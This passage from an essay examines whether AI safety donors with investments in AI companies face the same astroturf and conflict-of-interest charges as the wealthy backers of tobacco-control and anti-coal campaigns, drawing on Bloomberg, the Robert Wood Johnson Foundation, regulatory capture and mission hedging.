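# AI safety donors with stakes in AI companies, compared with the donors behind tobacco and climate campaigns

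## The astroturf charge and how tobacco and climate campaigners answered it

AI safety campaigners, researchers and policy groups press governments and companies to guard against severe harm from artificial intelligence. A few wealthy donors supply much of their money, and several of these donors founded AI companies or own shares in them. Critics use this to dismiss parts of the movement as *astroturf*, a campaign that looks like spontaneous public support but that a hidden sponsor organises and pays for.

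Campaigners against tobacco and fossil fuels also relied on a few very rich backers, and they were accused of astroturfing before AI safety advocates were. AI safety advocates can try to borrow their five main replies. But most of the earlier donors had no money in the industries they opposed, and some of the replies depended on that fact, so each one needs to be examined separately.

### What counts as astroturf

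The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* traces the term "astroturf", a play on a brand of artificial grass, to Lloyd Bentsen, a senator from Texas. The usual examples are small, such as a lobbyist who drafts an angry letter and finds a compliant local to send it to the hometown newspaper, or a Washington office that sends young staff to wave placards at a meeting in Iowa. Tobacco Tactics, a reference site about the tobacco industry, defines astroturfing as the faking of a grassroots movement whose agenda and strategy a hidden organisation controls. It describes a larger case, the National Smokers Alliance, which the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller created in 1993 on behalf of the cigarette company Philip Morris.

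In *Astroturf*, the economists Lyon and Maxwell (2004) model a firm that covertly subsidises a group with similar views so that the group lobbies when it normally would not. They call it a bear hug when a firm openly pays a group to change its lobbying. The people in an astroturf group may be sincere, but the hidden subsidy can mislead officials. A group that lobbies at its own expense shows how much it cares, and an official who does not know about the subsidy reads too much into the effort. Yet Lyon and Maxwell found that the bear hug, though open, also makes lobbying less informative and leaves the public decision-maker worse off.

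A foundation that announces a grant to a like-minded charity is therefore not astroturfing in the strict sense, but accusers rarely use the term that strictly. On 30 July 2014 the Republican minority on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee published a report accusing a "Billionaire's Club" of directing the environmental movement through private foundations. The senators' staff called Bold Nebraska, a group that fought the Keystone XL oil pipeline, "faux grassroots" and a shield for wealthy outsiders. Some of their objections were to concealment, including a donors' association's refusal to give Congress its membership list and the use of fiscal sponsorship, which they described as a charity selling the use of its non-profit status for a fee. The rest were to donors' control of the movement, and would have applied even if every grant had been public.

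### Who paid

In the United States, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the country's largest health philanthropy, led the funding of tobacco control from 1991. It spent more than $700 million, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, including $99 million on state coalitions that pushed for higher cigarette taxes and $84 million on the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, which it launched in 1996 with several health charities. The foundation also had a tie to industry, since former executives of the health products company Johnson & Johnson sat on its board, according to SourceWatch's *Robert Wood Johnson Foundation*. Outside the United States, the main donor was Michael Bloomberg, the founder of a financial information company and mayor of New York from 2002 to 2013. He gave $125 million in 2006 and added $220 million in 2012, according to announcements from the CDC Foundation, a partner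 in the work. By 2021 his commitment had reached nearly $1 billion, most of it for poor and middle-income countries, according to Gunther (2021), *Bloomberg's Millions Funded an Effective Campaign Against Vaping*. He also gave a separate $160 million in 2019 for a three-year campaign against flavoured e-cigarettes.

Bloomberg was also the largest named donor to the campaign against coal. In July 2011 Bloomberg Philanthropies committed $50 million over four years to Beyond Coal, the campaign of the Sierra Club, an environmental membership organisation, to retire a third of the country's coal plants by 2020. The money paid for 100 new staff, which doubled the campaign's workforce, according to Grist (2011). He gave another $30 million in 2015, which more than a dozen other funders matched, among them the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations, as Inside Climate News' *Bloomberg Pours $30 Million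 More Into Fighting Coal* recorded. A further $64 million followed in the autumn of 2017, and brought the three gifts to $144 million. In June 2019 he pledged $500 million to fight climate change. By then coal's share of American electricity had fallen from 42% to about 25%, according to Storrow (2019), in *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?*

AI safety advocacy has a similarly short list of backers. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have funded it through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk. Elon Musk gave that institute $10 million in 2015 for AI safety research. All three men have also invested in AI companies,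 while Bloomberg has no known comparable investment connected to his tobacco giving.

### The no-gain defence

In 2014 reporters kept comparing Tom Steyer, a liberal investor who was spending heavily on climate politics, with the conservative industrialists Charles and David Koch. Steyer responded in a radio interview on 24 February that the Kochs were pushing ideas that would make them richer (KUNC, 2014). In April he told C-SPAN that his own causes "have nothing to do with our incomes or assets" (Talking Points Memo, *Billionaire Tom Steyer Slaps Down Koch Brothers Comparison*).

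This reply works only if the donor owns nothing that gains value when the policy passes. Owning nothing in the opposed industry is not enough, because a donor who fights one product may hold shares in its rival. Outsiders also need some way to check. The reply is also relevant only if the critic suspected a profit motive. A Koch spokesperson, quoted in The Baffler's *Billionaire Donors and True Believers*, disputed the contrast, calling Steyer's claim "false and disingenuous" because Koch opposed all mandates and subsidies. Both sides treated personal gain as discrediting and denied having any.

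Bloomberg's anti-tobacco campaign is a cleaner case. His fortune came from Bloomberg LP, which sells financial data and does not benefit from smoking bans. LittleSis' *Michael Bloomberg is sold as a climate hero* reports that he held an 88% stake in the company in 2018. Gunther, who quoted some of the harshest critics of the anti-vaping campaign at length, reported no tobacco holding. But the claim that Bloomberg had none rests on an absence of evidence, since Willett Advisors, the private firm that invests his personal and philanthropic wealth, discloses almost nothing about its holdings.

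If the claim is true, it rules out the idea that Bloomberg fought cigarettes to get richer, but it does not answer the complaint that one rich man had too much say. Rob Reich, a professor at Stanford, argues that philanthropy by the very rich is an exercise of power, and Gunther gave that as his reason to examine the vaping campaign in *Vaping can benefit public health*. He found that Bloomberg supplied $9.4 million, or 84% of the money raised, for the campaigns behind two San Francisco referenda on e-cigarettes. The American cancer, heart and lung charities all received grants from Bloomberg, and all had gone from cautiously accepting e-cigarettes for smokers who could not quit to opposing them. An executive of the cancer charity said it changed its advice because vaping had grown and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had failed to regulate it, and Gunther did not show that the grants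 caused the change. But Ethan Nadelmann, a former head of the Drug Policy Alliance, told Gunther that the opposing view had "essentially, no philanthropic funding". A donor who provides most of a field's money can shape it this way without any dishonesty.

In the Philippines, critics of Bloomberg's money complained of undue influence, and one official answered as if they had complained of a conflict of interest. In 2021 lawmakers there investigated grants to government agencies from The Union, an anti-tobacco organisation that Bloomberg's initiative funds. A draft House committee report that Citizens Against Government Waste (2024) posted online records that the Philippine FDA accepted $150,430 in 2017 to strengthen its tobacco regulation. In the *Philippine Daily Inquirer*'s *Foreign grants aimed at swaying local policy an attack on PH sovereignty*, the lawmaker Nograles put the total for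 several agencies at $2.5 million and called it "an attack on the sovereignty" of the country. He did not allege that Bloomberg would profit. Domingo, the FDA's head, nonetheless told VERA Files that the agency had followed the rules on grants and ensured there was no conflict of interest. His colleague Rivera gave a more relevant answer, which the Manila Bulletin reported. He said the agency would have banned the products if it had followed its donor, but it chose strict regulation. This answered the charge of undue influence with evidence that the donor did not get its way, which showing that the donor would not have made money could not do.

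### Bloomberg's gas holdings

Bloomberg cannot claim without qualification that he had nothing to gain financially from the campaign against coal. In August 2011, within weeks of his first gift, the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, published *Does Mayor Bloomberg Stand to Profit from Sierra Club's "Beyond Coal" Campaign?* (2011), which asked what would replace coal power and whether he had invested in it. The writer sent him the question on Twitter on 7 August and had received no answer by 23 August.

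Some evidence of Willett's energy investments came out later. A Willett manager described the firm to a trade publication in 2013 as "natural gas bulls". Steven Rattner, who ran Willett, said on television in 2015 that it invested a lot in energy and so "we have a dog in this fight". In 2019, a court disclosure required by the bankruptcy of White Star Petroleum, an Oklahoma oil and gas fracking company, showed that Willett's funds owned 6.4% of it. The Intercept (2020) gathered these statements and documents from public sources, since Willett did not volunteer them.

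Gas competes with coal as a fuel for power plants, so Bloomberg's stake in gas may gain value when the coal industry shrinks. The author Naomi Klein, whom LittleSis quoted, suggested that his environmental giving may have raised the value of his gas assets, although she allowed that there might be no connection. Patricia Harris, who runs Bloomberg Philanthropies, has written that new gas plants began to undercut the coal campaign's progress, which confirms that gas replaced some of the lost coal power.

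The theory that Bloomberg funded the fight against coal to benefit his gas investments is still weak. White Star's assets were worth at most $1 billion, so a 6.4% share was worth no more than $64 million before debts, and the company went bankrupt. His gifts came to $144 million. From 2019 his successor campaign, Beyond Carbon, also set out to block planned gas plants, which would hurt gas investors. However, the total size of his gas holdings is unknown, and he openly favoured fracking in the years when he held them. He did have a stake in the coal fight, but his gain from it, if any, was probably small next to what he gave away.

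### The evidence defence

When Steven Schroeder became president of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation in 1991, some of his trustees feared the controversy that a tobacco programme would bring. He won them over with what he called the power of numbers: more than 400,000 Americans died each year of diseases related to smoking, and 3,000 children took up smoking each day (Marchetti, 1996, *Charities Try to Snuff Out Smoking*). In public, campaigners use the same numbers to answer critics of their funding, arguing that if independent science has proven the harm, it does not matter who pays to publicise it.

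That defence holds only if the harm is well established by people who did not depend on the donor, and if the policy follows from the harm. Cigarettes met both conditions with little trouble, since the Surgeon General's warning of 1964 came decades before either donor's campaign. The defence was harder to make for e-cigarettes. After Gunther's article, Kelly Henning of Bloomberg Philanthropies, Matthew Myers of Tobacco-Free Kids and Robin Koval of the Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking organisation, replied in a letter to the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* of 29 March 2021. They conceded that much about e-cigarettes remained unknown, but cited 3.6 million young users, 1.3 million of whom vaped frequently or daily. They also wrote that every major American public-health authority to review the evidence had found it inadequate to show that e-cigarettes help smokers quit.

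That appeal rightly rests on authorities beyond the donor's own grantees. But harm to teenagers does not settle whether a city should deny adults a product that may be much less dangerous than cigarettes. Kenneth Warner, a former dean of public health at the University of Michigan, had modelled the trade-off and found that e-cigarettes saved more lives than they took under all but the very worst-case assumptions. Other respected researchers supported a ban on flavours. Bloomberg went well past the evidence when he suggested on CBS News that a child who vaped might lose 10 or 15 IQ points. Gunther found that no reputable scientist believed this claim, and Clive Bates, a former head of the British charity Action on Smoking and Health, called it "a good illustration of the danger of Bloomberg and his money". The funder's identity matters only while a question is open, because the funder then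 helps to decide which researchers the public hears.

### The disclosure defence

Bloomberg announced his first gift to Beyond Coal in person, beside the Sierra Club's director Michael Brune, outside a coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia. Astroturf in Lyon and Maxwell's sense requires a covert subsidy, so the charge fails when the donor, the amount and the recipient are all public. Disclosure answers the charge only if it covers all the significant donors, and only for people whose complaint is deception.

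In an April 2014 C-SPAN interview, Tom Steyer said that his political committee was trying to be transparent, unlike the Kochs. He also said that a "handful of people" had given significant amounts, but he did not name them. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Liberal billionaire Tom Steyer refuses to disclose donors* pointed out that nobody could therefore verify whether those donors earned money from green energy policies.

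Bloomberg's gifts were public, but most of his holdings were not. When a journalist found in 2010 that his foundation had put money into offshore funds and an oil services company, he replied that the investments were "fully disclosed" and suited to growing money he was giving to charity. Afterwards, The Intercept reported, the foundation's tax returns began to list investments through entities with names such as "10413 Investment Holdings LLC" and did not show where the money went. Disclosing gifts answers the charge of a hidden sponsor, but anyone checking for a conflict of interest also needs to see the investments.

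### The membership defence

Aaron Mair, the president of the Sierra Club, opened his evidence to a Senate subcommittee on 7 October 2015 by calling the club the country's largest grassroots environmental organisation, with "2.4 million members and supporters" across all fifty states (Mair, 2015, *Statement of Aaron Mair*). He could use that figure to show broad support without having to mention Bloomberg. Two years later Brune put the figure above 3 million when he thanked Bloomberg for the $64 million (Sierra Club, 2018). Activists had also answered the 2014 Senate report by pointing to their popular support. Jane Kleeb, the director of Bold Nebraska, spoke of "citizen-led groups", and Jamie Henn of the climate organisation 350.org told The Washington Times (2014) that it was ludicrous to imagine a secret club controlling "a movement of millions".

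Headcounts can establish that people joined, but the defence also requires that those people lead the campaign and would have campaigned for much the same thing without the donor. The Sierra Club does fairly well by this standard. Bloomberg's first gift was $12.5 million a year, about 16% of the club's $80 million annual budget, and the coal campaign already had staff before he arrived. (Inside Climate News counted the campaign as 13 years old in 2015, although Storrow dates its launch to Bloomberg's gift in 2011.) Yet the gift doubled the campaign's workforce, so a donor had great influence over which of the members' causes would grow fastest. The phrase "members and supporters" also covers people who have never paid dues.

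Tobacco control had a more awkward version of the problem, because foundations often passed over the groups that relied on small donations. Action on Smoking and Health in Washington, with a $1.2 million budget mostly from individuals, received very little foundation money, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation twice turned down Doctors Ought to Care, which mocked cigarette advertising. Tobacco-Free Kids started with $20 million from the foundation and a retired public relations executive, William Novelli, as its head. It could still call on allies with real members, such as the American Cancer Society, whose advocacy arm had a presence in every congressional district.

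The other side has members too. After Bloomberg's 2015 gift, Cecil Roberts, the president of the United Mine Workers of America, called it "an affront to every working and retired coal miner" in a statement that ISHN carried. A movement that has members is not a shell, but the public may still disagree with it.

### The industry-spending defence

On 30 July 2014 Kleeb also said she was anxiously awaiting a matching report on campaign donations from "Big Oil" and its front groups. The Senate report had listed $140,000 in grants from the Tides Foundation to her organisation, Bold Nebraska, over about three years. Bold Nebraska cited $6 million that Republican senators had received from the fossil fuel industry since 1999. Greenpeace answered the same report by citing Robert Brulle of Drexel University, who found that 140 foundations had given $558 million between 2003 and 2010 to almost 100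 organisations that deny climate change. The Greenpeace writer added that David Vitter, the senator behind the report, owned shares in an electric utility with large coal plants.

Such a comparison works only if the other side spends more, acts from self-interest and conceals that it is doing so. Campaigners could often show the first two. In San Francisco the tobacco companies, led by the e-cigarette maker Juul, spent far more than Bloomberg and lost both votes. Concealment was an issue in 1994, when Californians voted on Proposition 188, which would have set statewide smoking limits and repealed stricter local ones. The California Wellness Foundation paid $4 million for a public information campaign that told voters, among other things, that five major tobacco companies supported the measure, and voters rejected it. Brulle's figure fits this comparison less well because it counts gifts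 from foundations and does not show that the money came from oil or coal companies.

Even at its strongest, the reply that the other side spends more doesn't refute the astroturf charge, because a movement can be outspent and still be one man's project. The reply is persuasive when listeners must choose between two separate funded camps, one of which profits from the harm. Bloomberg's camp and the cigarette companies were clearly separate. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Musk, however, funded warnings about an industry in which they also invested, so a critic can count their money on either side. Which of the five replies still hold when the donor owns part of the industry?

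## What a financial stake is and which way it pulls

A *stake* means shares or other property whose value changes with the fortunes of a company or industry. The *direction of interest* is whether the donor would gain or lose if lawmakers adopted the policy in question, which depends on what the donor owns and how the policy would affect its value. A donor may support a policy that would lower the value of their own shares, so a stake alone doesn't show that they are campaigning for profit, although critics often conclude that it does.

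### Conflict of interest

Medicine has long had to deal with researchers and doctors who take money from drug companies, and the Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) carefully defines *conflict of interest*. (The Institute acknowledged that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation helped pay for the study.) The report distinguishes a *primary interest*, such as the welfare of patients, from a *secondary interest*, such as money, professional advancement or favours to friends and family. It defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about the primary one.

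On this definition, the conflict exists whether or not the money changes anybody's mind. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the study's second chapter, gives the committee's reasons. Outsiders usually can't find out someone's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. People with a conflict often ask others to judge their decisions and ignore their finances, but most of those affected can't judge the decisions, and experts may only be able to do so after the damage has happened. People can also be influenced without noticing it, so even an honest assurance doesn't settle the matter. The committee regarded actual distortion of a judgment by money as a different kind of offence, such as scientific misconduct. Saying that a donor has a conflict of interest therefore describes the donor's situation and implies nothing about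 their character.

The committee wrote its definition for professionals with duties to patients and students, whereas a donor has no such duty and can spend money on any lawful cause. The definition still fits a donor who asks officials and the public to trust that a campaign serves their safety, because public safety is then the primary interest. It fits the grant officers and researchers paid by the donor even better, because they have professional duties.

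Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee considered how likely undue influence is, which depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's freedom to decide. It also considered how much harm could follow, given the importance of the primary interest, the number of people affected, and how accountable the person is. A founder who has most of a fortune in one company and personally chooses which campaigns to fund has a serious conflict by nearly all of these measures, even if the shares have never affected a grant. The committee would still let a conflict continue if the benefits outweighed the risks and there were safeguards.

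### Four kinds of donor

A donor with no stake earns nothing if the campaign succeeds, so they can truthfully defend themselves by saying they don't stand to gain financially. Other people may earn something, and the donor may enjoy the recognition.

A donor with a *rival-product stake* owns something that sells better when the opposed industry shrinks, such as nicotine patches or natural gas, and so gains if the campaign succeeds. A donor can also gain this way within a single industry, if a campaign against one company sends its customers to a competitor in which the donor has shares.

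Some donors made a fortune in the industry and have since sold their holdings. If the campaign succeeds, the buyers of those shares bear the loss, and the donors neither gain nor lose. Critics can still say that the money came from the harm. They can also check whether the sale was complete, because a former owner may have kept a board seat or a right to later payments tied to the company's results.

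A donor who currently holds a stake in an industry may gain or lose from its regulation. Regulation usually costs a company something, but it may cost the company's competitors more. Whether the donor gains therefore depends on the details of the rule, and two campaigners who both call for "regulation" may be asking for rules with opposite effects on the same shares.

Donors can fit more than one description. Someone who has sold half of their shares has both money already made from the company and a current stake in it, so the concerns about each apply to them.

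### Who holds the shares

Shares that a donor owns personally are the clearest example of a financial stake, because the donor can spend any gain on anything. A promise to give the shares away does not change this until the donor transfers them.

A spouse's shares matter nearly as much as the donor's own. Couples commonly share their wealth, so a donor who owns no shares but whose spouse owns many still has something to gain. The committee also counted favours to family among the secondary interests. The argument is weaker for siblings and friends, whose gains the donor does not normally share, but the committee's definition does not exclude them.

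Giving shares to a foundation removes most of the donor's private gain, because any rise in their value goes to the grant budget, but it leaves a conflict of interest in place. The Institute of Medicine committee thought that payments to an institution generally raise less concern than payments that add to one person's income. It still devoted a whole chapter to institutional conflicts, which arise when an institution's own financial interests, or those of its senior officials, put its main purposes at risk. Officials' reputations and jobs may depend on the institution's finances, which can make them reluctant to sell or question a profitable holding. A larger budget also gives a donor who controls the foundation more influence over the field, which was the complaint against Bloomberg's anti-vaping money.

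### When regulation makes an owner richer

A simple model can be used to work out whether a donor with a current stake in a company would gain or lose financially from a new rule. Suppose the company's value is the size of its market multiplied by its share of that market. The rule cuts the market by a fraction *a*, because some products become illegal or more expensive. It also raises the company's share by a fraction *b*, because some competitors cannot afford to comply. The company is then worth (1 − *a*)(1 + *b*) times what it was before. Its owners gain only if this is greater than 1, which means *b* must be greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

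The figures below are illustrative and describe no real company. They start from a holding worth $10 billion.

| Fall in the market (*a*) | Rise in the company's share (*b*) | Holding afterwards | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | $8.8 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| 20% | 25% | $10 billion | none |
| 20% | 40% | $11.2 billion | +$1.2 billion |
| 50% | 40% | $7 billion | −$3 billion |

The rise in share, *b*, is proportional, so a company that goes from 20% of the market to 25% has *b* = 25%. The rise needed to break even grows much faster than the cut in the market. If the market halves, a company must double its share to break even, and if the market falls by 80%, it needs five times its old share.

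A company's gain is also limited because it cannot have more than the whole market. With a 20% cut, a company that already has at least 80% of the market cannot come out ahead, however many competitors the rule drives out. Owners as a group always lose in this model, because companies can gain market share only from each other. A donor who held every company in proportion to its size would lose exactly the fraction *a*.

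High compliance costs are one reason for a large *b*. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large, established drug companies are far better able than small innovators to pay for proving to the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective. Banking rules under the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman argued that a rule which improves health or safety can also reduce competition, though he did not think this made such rules bad on balance.

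The model does not include profit margins. Compliance costs reduce margins, which makes regulation worse for owners than the table shows, but a rule that keeps out new competitors may let the remaining companies raise their prices. Some rules may also enlarge a market by giving customers a reason to trust the product, which could benefit every company in it.

Even an owner who would gain from a rule has to compare that gain with the cost of campaigning for it. If the rule would add $1.2 billion to the value of a holding, a $60 million gift pays for itself only if it raises the chance of the rule passing by more than five percentage points. That is a lot to expect from one gift, although the required increase is smaller for larger holdings.

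### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the economist Bruce Yandle, explained how people with different motives come to support the same rule. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, and had earlier reviewed proposed federal regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability. He had expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some were afraid that he would succeed.

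The name comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, favoured them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Neither group had to lie or speak to the other.

Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added that bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists may care more about the principle. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. In terms of the model, a ban on sales raises the bootleggers' market share, while a ban on drinking shrinks the market.

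One of his real cases is the rule, adopted under the Clean Air Act in 1977, that every new coal-fired power plant must install costly scrubbers to clean its emissions, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because western producers of cleaner coal lost much of their advantage. Another case is the protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the protections closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's profit for the first quarter of 1992 rose by 81% to $86.6 million. The owners gained from the higher price of lumber, an effect the simple model leaves out.

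In these cases, a company gained from a rule that activists wanted. That doesn't show that the company caused the rule, and the owl protections followed a series of court decisions. It also doesn't show that the activists were wrong, since a rule can both protect the public and enrich a company.

Yandle described two distinct groups, but a donor with a current stake can belong to both, and outsiders then cannot tell which motive led to the gift. His point about details suggests that they can look at which version of the rule the donor supports. A sincere donor should be as willing to back a version that hurts their own company as one that mostly hurts its competitors. This evidence is imperfect, because a donor can have honest reasons for preferring a rule that happens to suit large companies.

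### Regulatory capture

Economists call it *regulatory capture* when rules or regulators come to serve the companies they exist to restrain. The idea owes most to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and that the regulation mainly benefits the industry. Stigler never used the phrase in that article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Peltzman later modified the theory, arguing that regulators have to balance competing demands, so no single group gets everything it wants.

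An accusation of capture can be more or less serious, depending on the definition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adopts the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which includes any process through which special interests affect state intervention. Almost any successful lobbying would count, including lobbying by charities. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition, which appears in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, is much narrower. It requires that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. By that definition, Weyerhaeuser's windfall from the owl protections is not enough to show capture.

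Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that accusations of capture often go well beyond the evidence. In a much-quoted letter from 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railroads, because the regulator would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter doesn't show that his prediction came true. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust after they had paid to comply, and he presumed that they liked the barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss objected that rules also survive through inertia or because the public likes them. Likewise, if a donor who owns part of a company would gain from a rule, the donor has a possible motive, but a critic still needs evidence that the motive had any effect.

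AI may be more open to regulatory capture than most industries. *Law Proofing the Future* says the danger grows where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators and a few firms have most of the resources. Officials who know little about AI turn for advice to dominant companies that have a stake in the outcome. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator for AI, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades, and adds that large firms have more often exploited existing rules. This is some reason to doubt that the companies are behind calls for regulation, but the industry had few rules of its own in that period, and AI companies now have more to gain or lose from how new ones are written.

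### A donor who would lose money by winning

Suppose a donor holds $10 billion in one company, intends to give all of it away, and pays for a campaign that would shrink the company's market by 20% and raise its share of that market by 10%. If the campaign succeeded, the donor would lose $1.2 billion, so the accusation of campaigning for profit fails. Paying for the campaign is even a sign of sincerity, for the reason Lyon and Maxwell gave about groups that lobby at their own expense. But the loss would also leave $1.2 billion less for future grants. This situation is probably common among donors with large holdings, since *Most donors get risk wrong* reports that many of them keep the money they plan to give in a single company's stock.

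Arguably, the loss hardly matters, because it happens only when the problem has become smaller. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) develops a version of this idea, called *mission hedging*. In its basic model, a foundation that wants to reduce some harmful activity first chooses its investments. Then an event, such as a rise in smoking, changes both the amount of the activity and the value of the shares, and the foundation spends what it has. If each dollar does more good when the activity is greater, the foundation benefits from having more money then. For example, a marketing campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit helps more people for the same money when there are more smokers. A foundation that fights lung cancer might therefore do best by holding extra tobacco shares.

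She weighed this benefit against the shares' expected return and their exposure to the market as a whole. Ordinary investors diversify to reduce the ups and downs peculiar to one company, but the foundation she describes wants them if they follow its need for money. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that this was "a specific strategy for specific foundations", and she did not offer it as a general defence of owning harmful companies. It would not suit a university with no particular mission on climate change, for example.

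The strategy fits the donor in the hard case less well than it seems to. In the basic model, the shares have already earned their return by the time the foundation spends its money, so the model leaves out campaigns that themselves lower the share price. If a $10 million grant to such a campaign raises the chance of the rule by one percentage point and also reduces the expected value of the holding by $12 million, the total cost to the budget is $22 million. A foundation that wanted to protect its budget would therefore tend to prefer grants that did less damage to the company.

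Holding a stake in a single company creates another problem. The harm that worries the donor depends on the whole market, but the value of the stake also depends on the company's share of that market. If a more reckless competitor took the company's customers, the donor would have less money while the harm stayed the same or grew. Many donors also support several causes. If the same stake funds malaria nets, a successful campaign against the company leaves less money for nets without reducing malaria.

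So the donor still has a conflict of interest, although it now pulls against the campaign. The risk is that the donor will give too little or choose causes that don't threaten the company. A commenter on the writer Benjamin Todd's post about AI stocks raised this objection, imagining a donor who gives to AI safety "but not enough to actually damage the bottom lines" of the AI companies in the donor's portfolio. The commenter called on AI safety donors to sell, whatever the arguments for mission hedging. The comment describes this risk but isn't evidence about any particular donor. The best evidence would be the donor's grants, especially whether any have paid for work on a rule that would cost the donor's own company more than its competitors.

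## Donors who held a stake in a rival product

Bloomberg's gas holdings gave him a stake in a rival to coal, but the tobacco and climate campaigns both had clearer cases. The foundation that led the American fight against smoking had most of its wealth in Johnson & Johnson, which sold products for smokers trying to quit. People connected to a gas company secretly paid for the Sierra Club's campaign against coal. Al Gore, the former vice president, asked Congress to limit carbon emissions while he was a partner in a firm with large investments in clean energy. Critics attacked all of them, but the criticism did much more damage to the Sierra Club than to the others.

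### The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's shares

Robert Wood Johnson II, who ran Johnson & Johnson, set up his foundation in 1936 and filled its board with company executives. He gave it shares throughout his life and left it 10.4 million more when he died in 1968. After his estate was settled in the early 1970s, the foundation owned about 21.2% of the company and was its largest shareholder, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Our History*. Johnson had expected the trustees to keep the shares indefinitely and pay for grants out of the dividends, so that people he chose would keep their influence over the company. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 frustrated this plan by limiting how much of one company a foundation could own and requiring foundations to spend a minimum amount each year.

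The foundation took about half a century to sell the rest.

| Date | Johnson & Johnson shares held by the foundation |
|---|---|
| Early 1970s | About 21.2% of the company |
| End of 2001 | $5.46 billion, or 60% of the foundation's assets |
| End of 2002 | $4.66 billion, or 58% of its assets |
| End of 2013 | $1.19 billion |
| End of 2024 | $1.26 billion |
| End of March 2025 | $418 million |
| End of 2025 | None listed |

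The figures for 2001 and 2002 come from the audited accounts published in the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Annual Report 2002* (2002). The 2013 figure comes from a securities filing summarised in Blarkad's *Robert Wood Johnson Foundation Q4 2013 13F-HR Holdings* (2014). PipelineRoad, a directory of investors, took the year-end figures for 2024 and 2025 from the foundation's accounts. MarketBeat's *Robert Wood Johnson Foundation Trims Stock Position in Johnson & Johnson* reports the sale of more than six million shares between those dates.

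The tobacco campaign began in 1991, so for at least its first decade the money behind it came from an endowment that was mostly Johnson & Johnson stock. In 2002, the foundation made a $331 million gain from selling some of those shares. It awarded $556 million in grants that year, including $128 million to reduce the harm from tobacco, alcohol and illegal drugs.

Estimates of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's spending on tobacco control vary, mainly because they cover different years. Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Control Report* (2013), a rough draft, put the total at nearly $700 million for 1991 to 2009, close to the Philanthropy Roundtable's figure. LittleSis gives $446 million for 1991 to 2003. The spending included a $50 million grant in 1999 to the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005) described as still the largest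 the foundation had made to one organisation.

### The charge that the foundation was selling patches

Johnson & Johnson sold nicotine replacement products, which give smokers nicotine without the smoke. Smokers' groups and bar owners, who opposed the smoking bans, accused the foundation of campaigning to sell more of them. WhyQuit, a website whose editor urges smokers to quit without medicine, claimed in 2008 that Johnson & Johnson "likely" had the largest share of the American market. It also complained that federal guidelines on quitting did not disclose the foundation's grants to members of the panel that wrote them, or to their organisations. In *The SmokeLess States Program*, a post on an e-cigarette forum, the activist Vocalek asked whether the foundation's $99 million programme for state coalitions was "coalition? or collusion?". These posts show what critics believed, but they contain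 no evidence about the trustees' motives, and the market-share claim was the website's own guess.

The conflict of interest was still real. Higher cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws push smokers to quit, and some of them will buy patches or gum. According to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2011), the campaign also sought access to treatments for quitting, the policy that would most directly help their makers.

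But the possible gain looks far too small to explain the spending. Seven hundred million dollars is about 13% of what the holding was worth at the end of 2001, so the foundation could have come out ahead only if its campaign had made all of Johnson & Johnson about an eighth more valuable. Johnson & Johnson was the world's largest maker of health products, and nicotine replacement was a small part of its business. Competitors such as GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of Nicorette gum, would also have taken some of the extra sales. Any remaining gain would have gone to the foundation's grant budget, although former company executives on the board may have had shares of their own.

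The history of the campaign also fits the profit theory badly. Steven Schroeder was surprised to find the foundation doing little about smoking when he arrived, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (1996), and he then had to win over reluctant trustees. Trustees who wanted to use the foundation to sell nicotine products would have been easier to persuade. (This is only modest evidence, because the market for those products was still young.)

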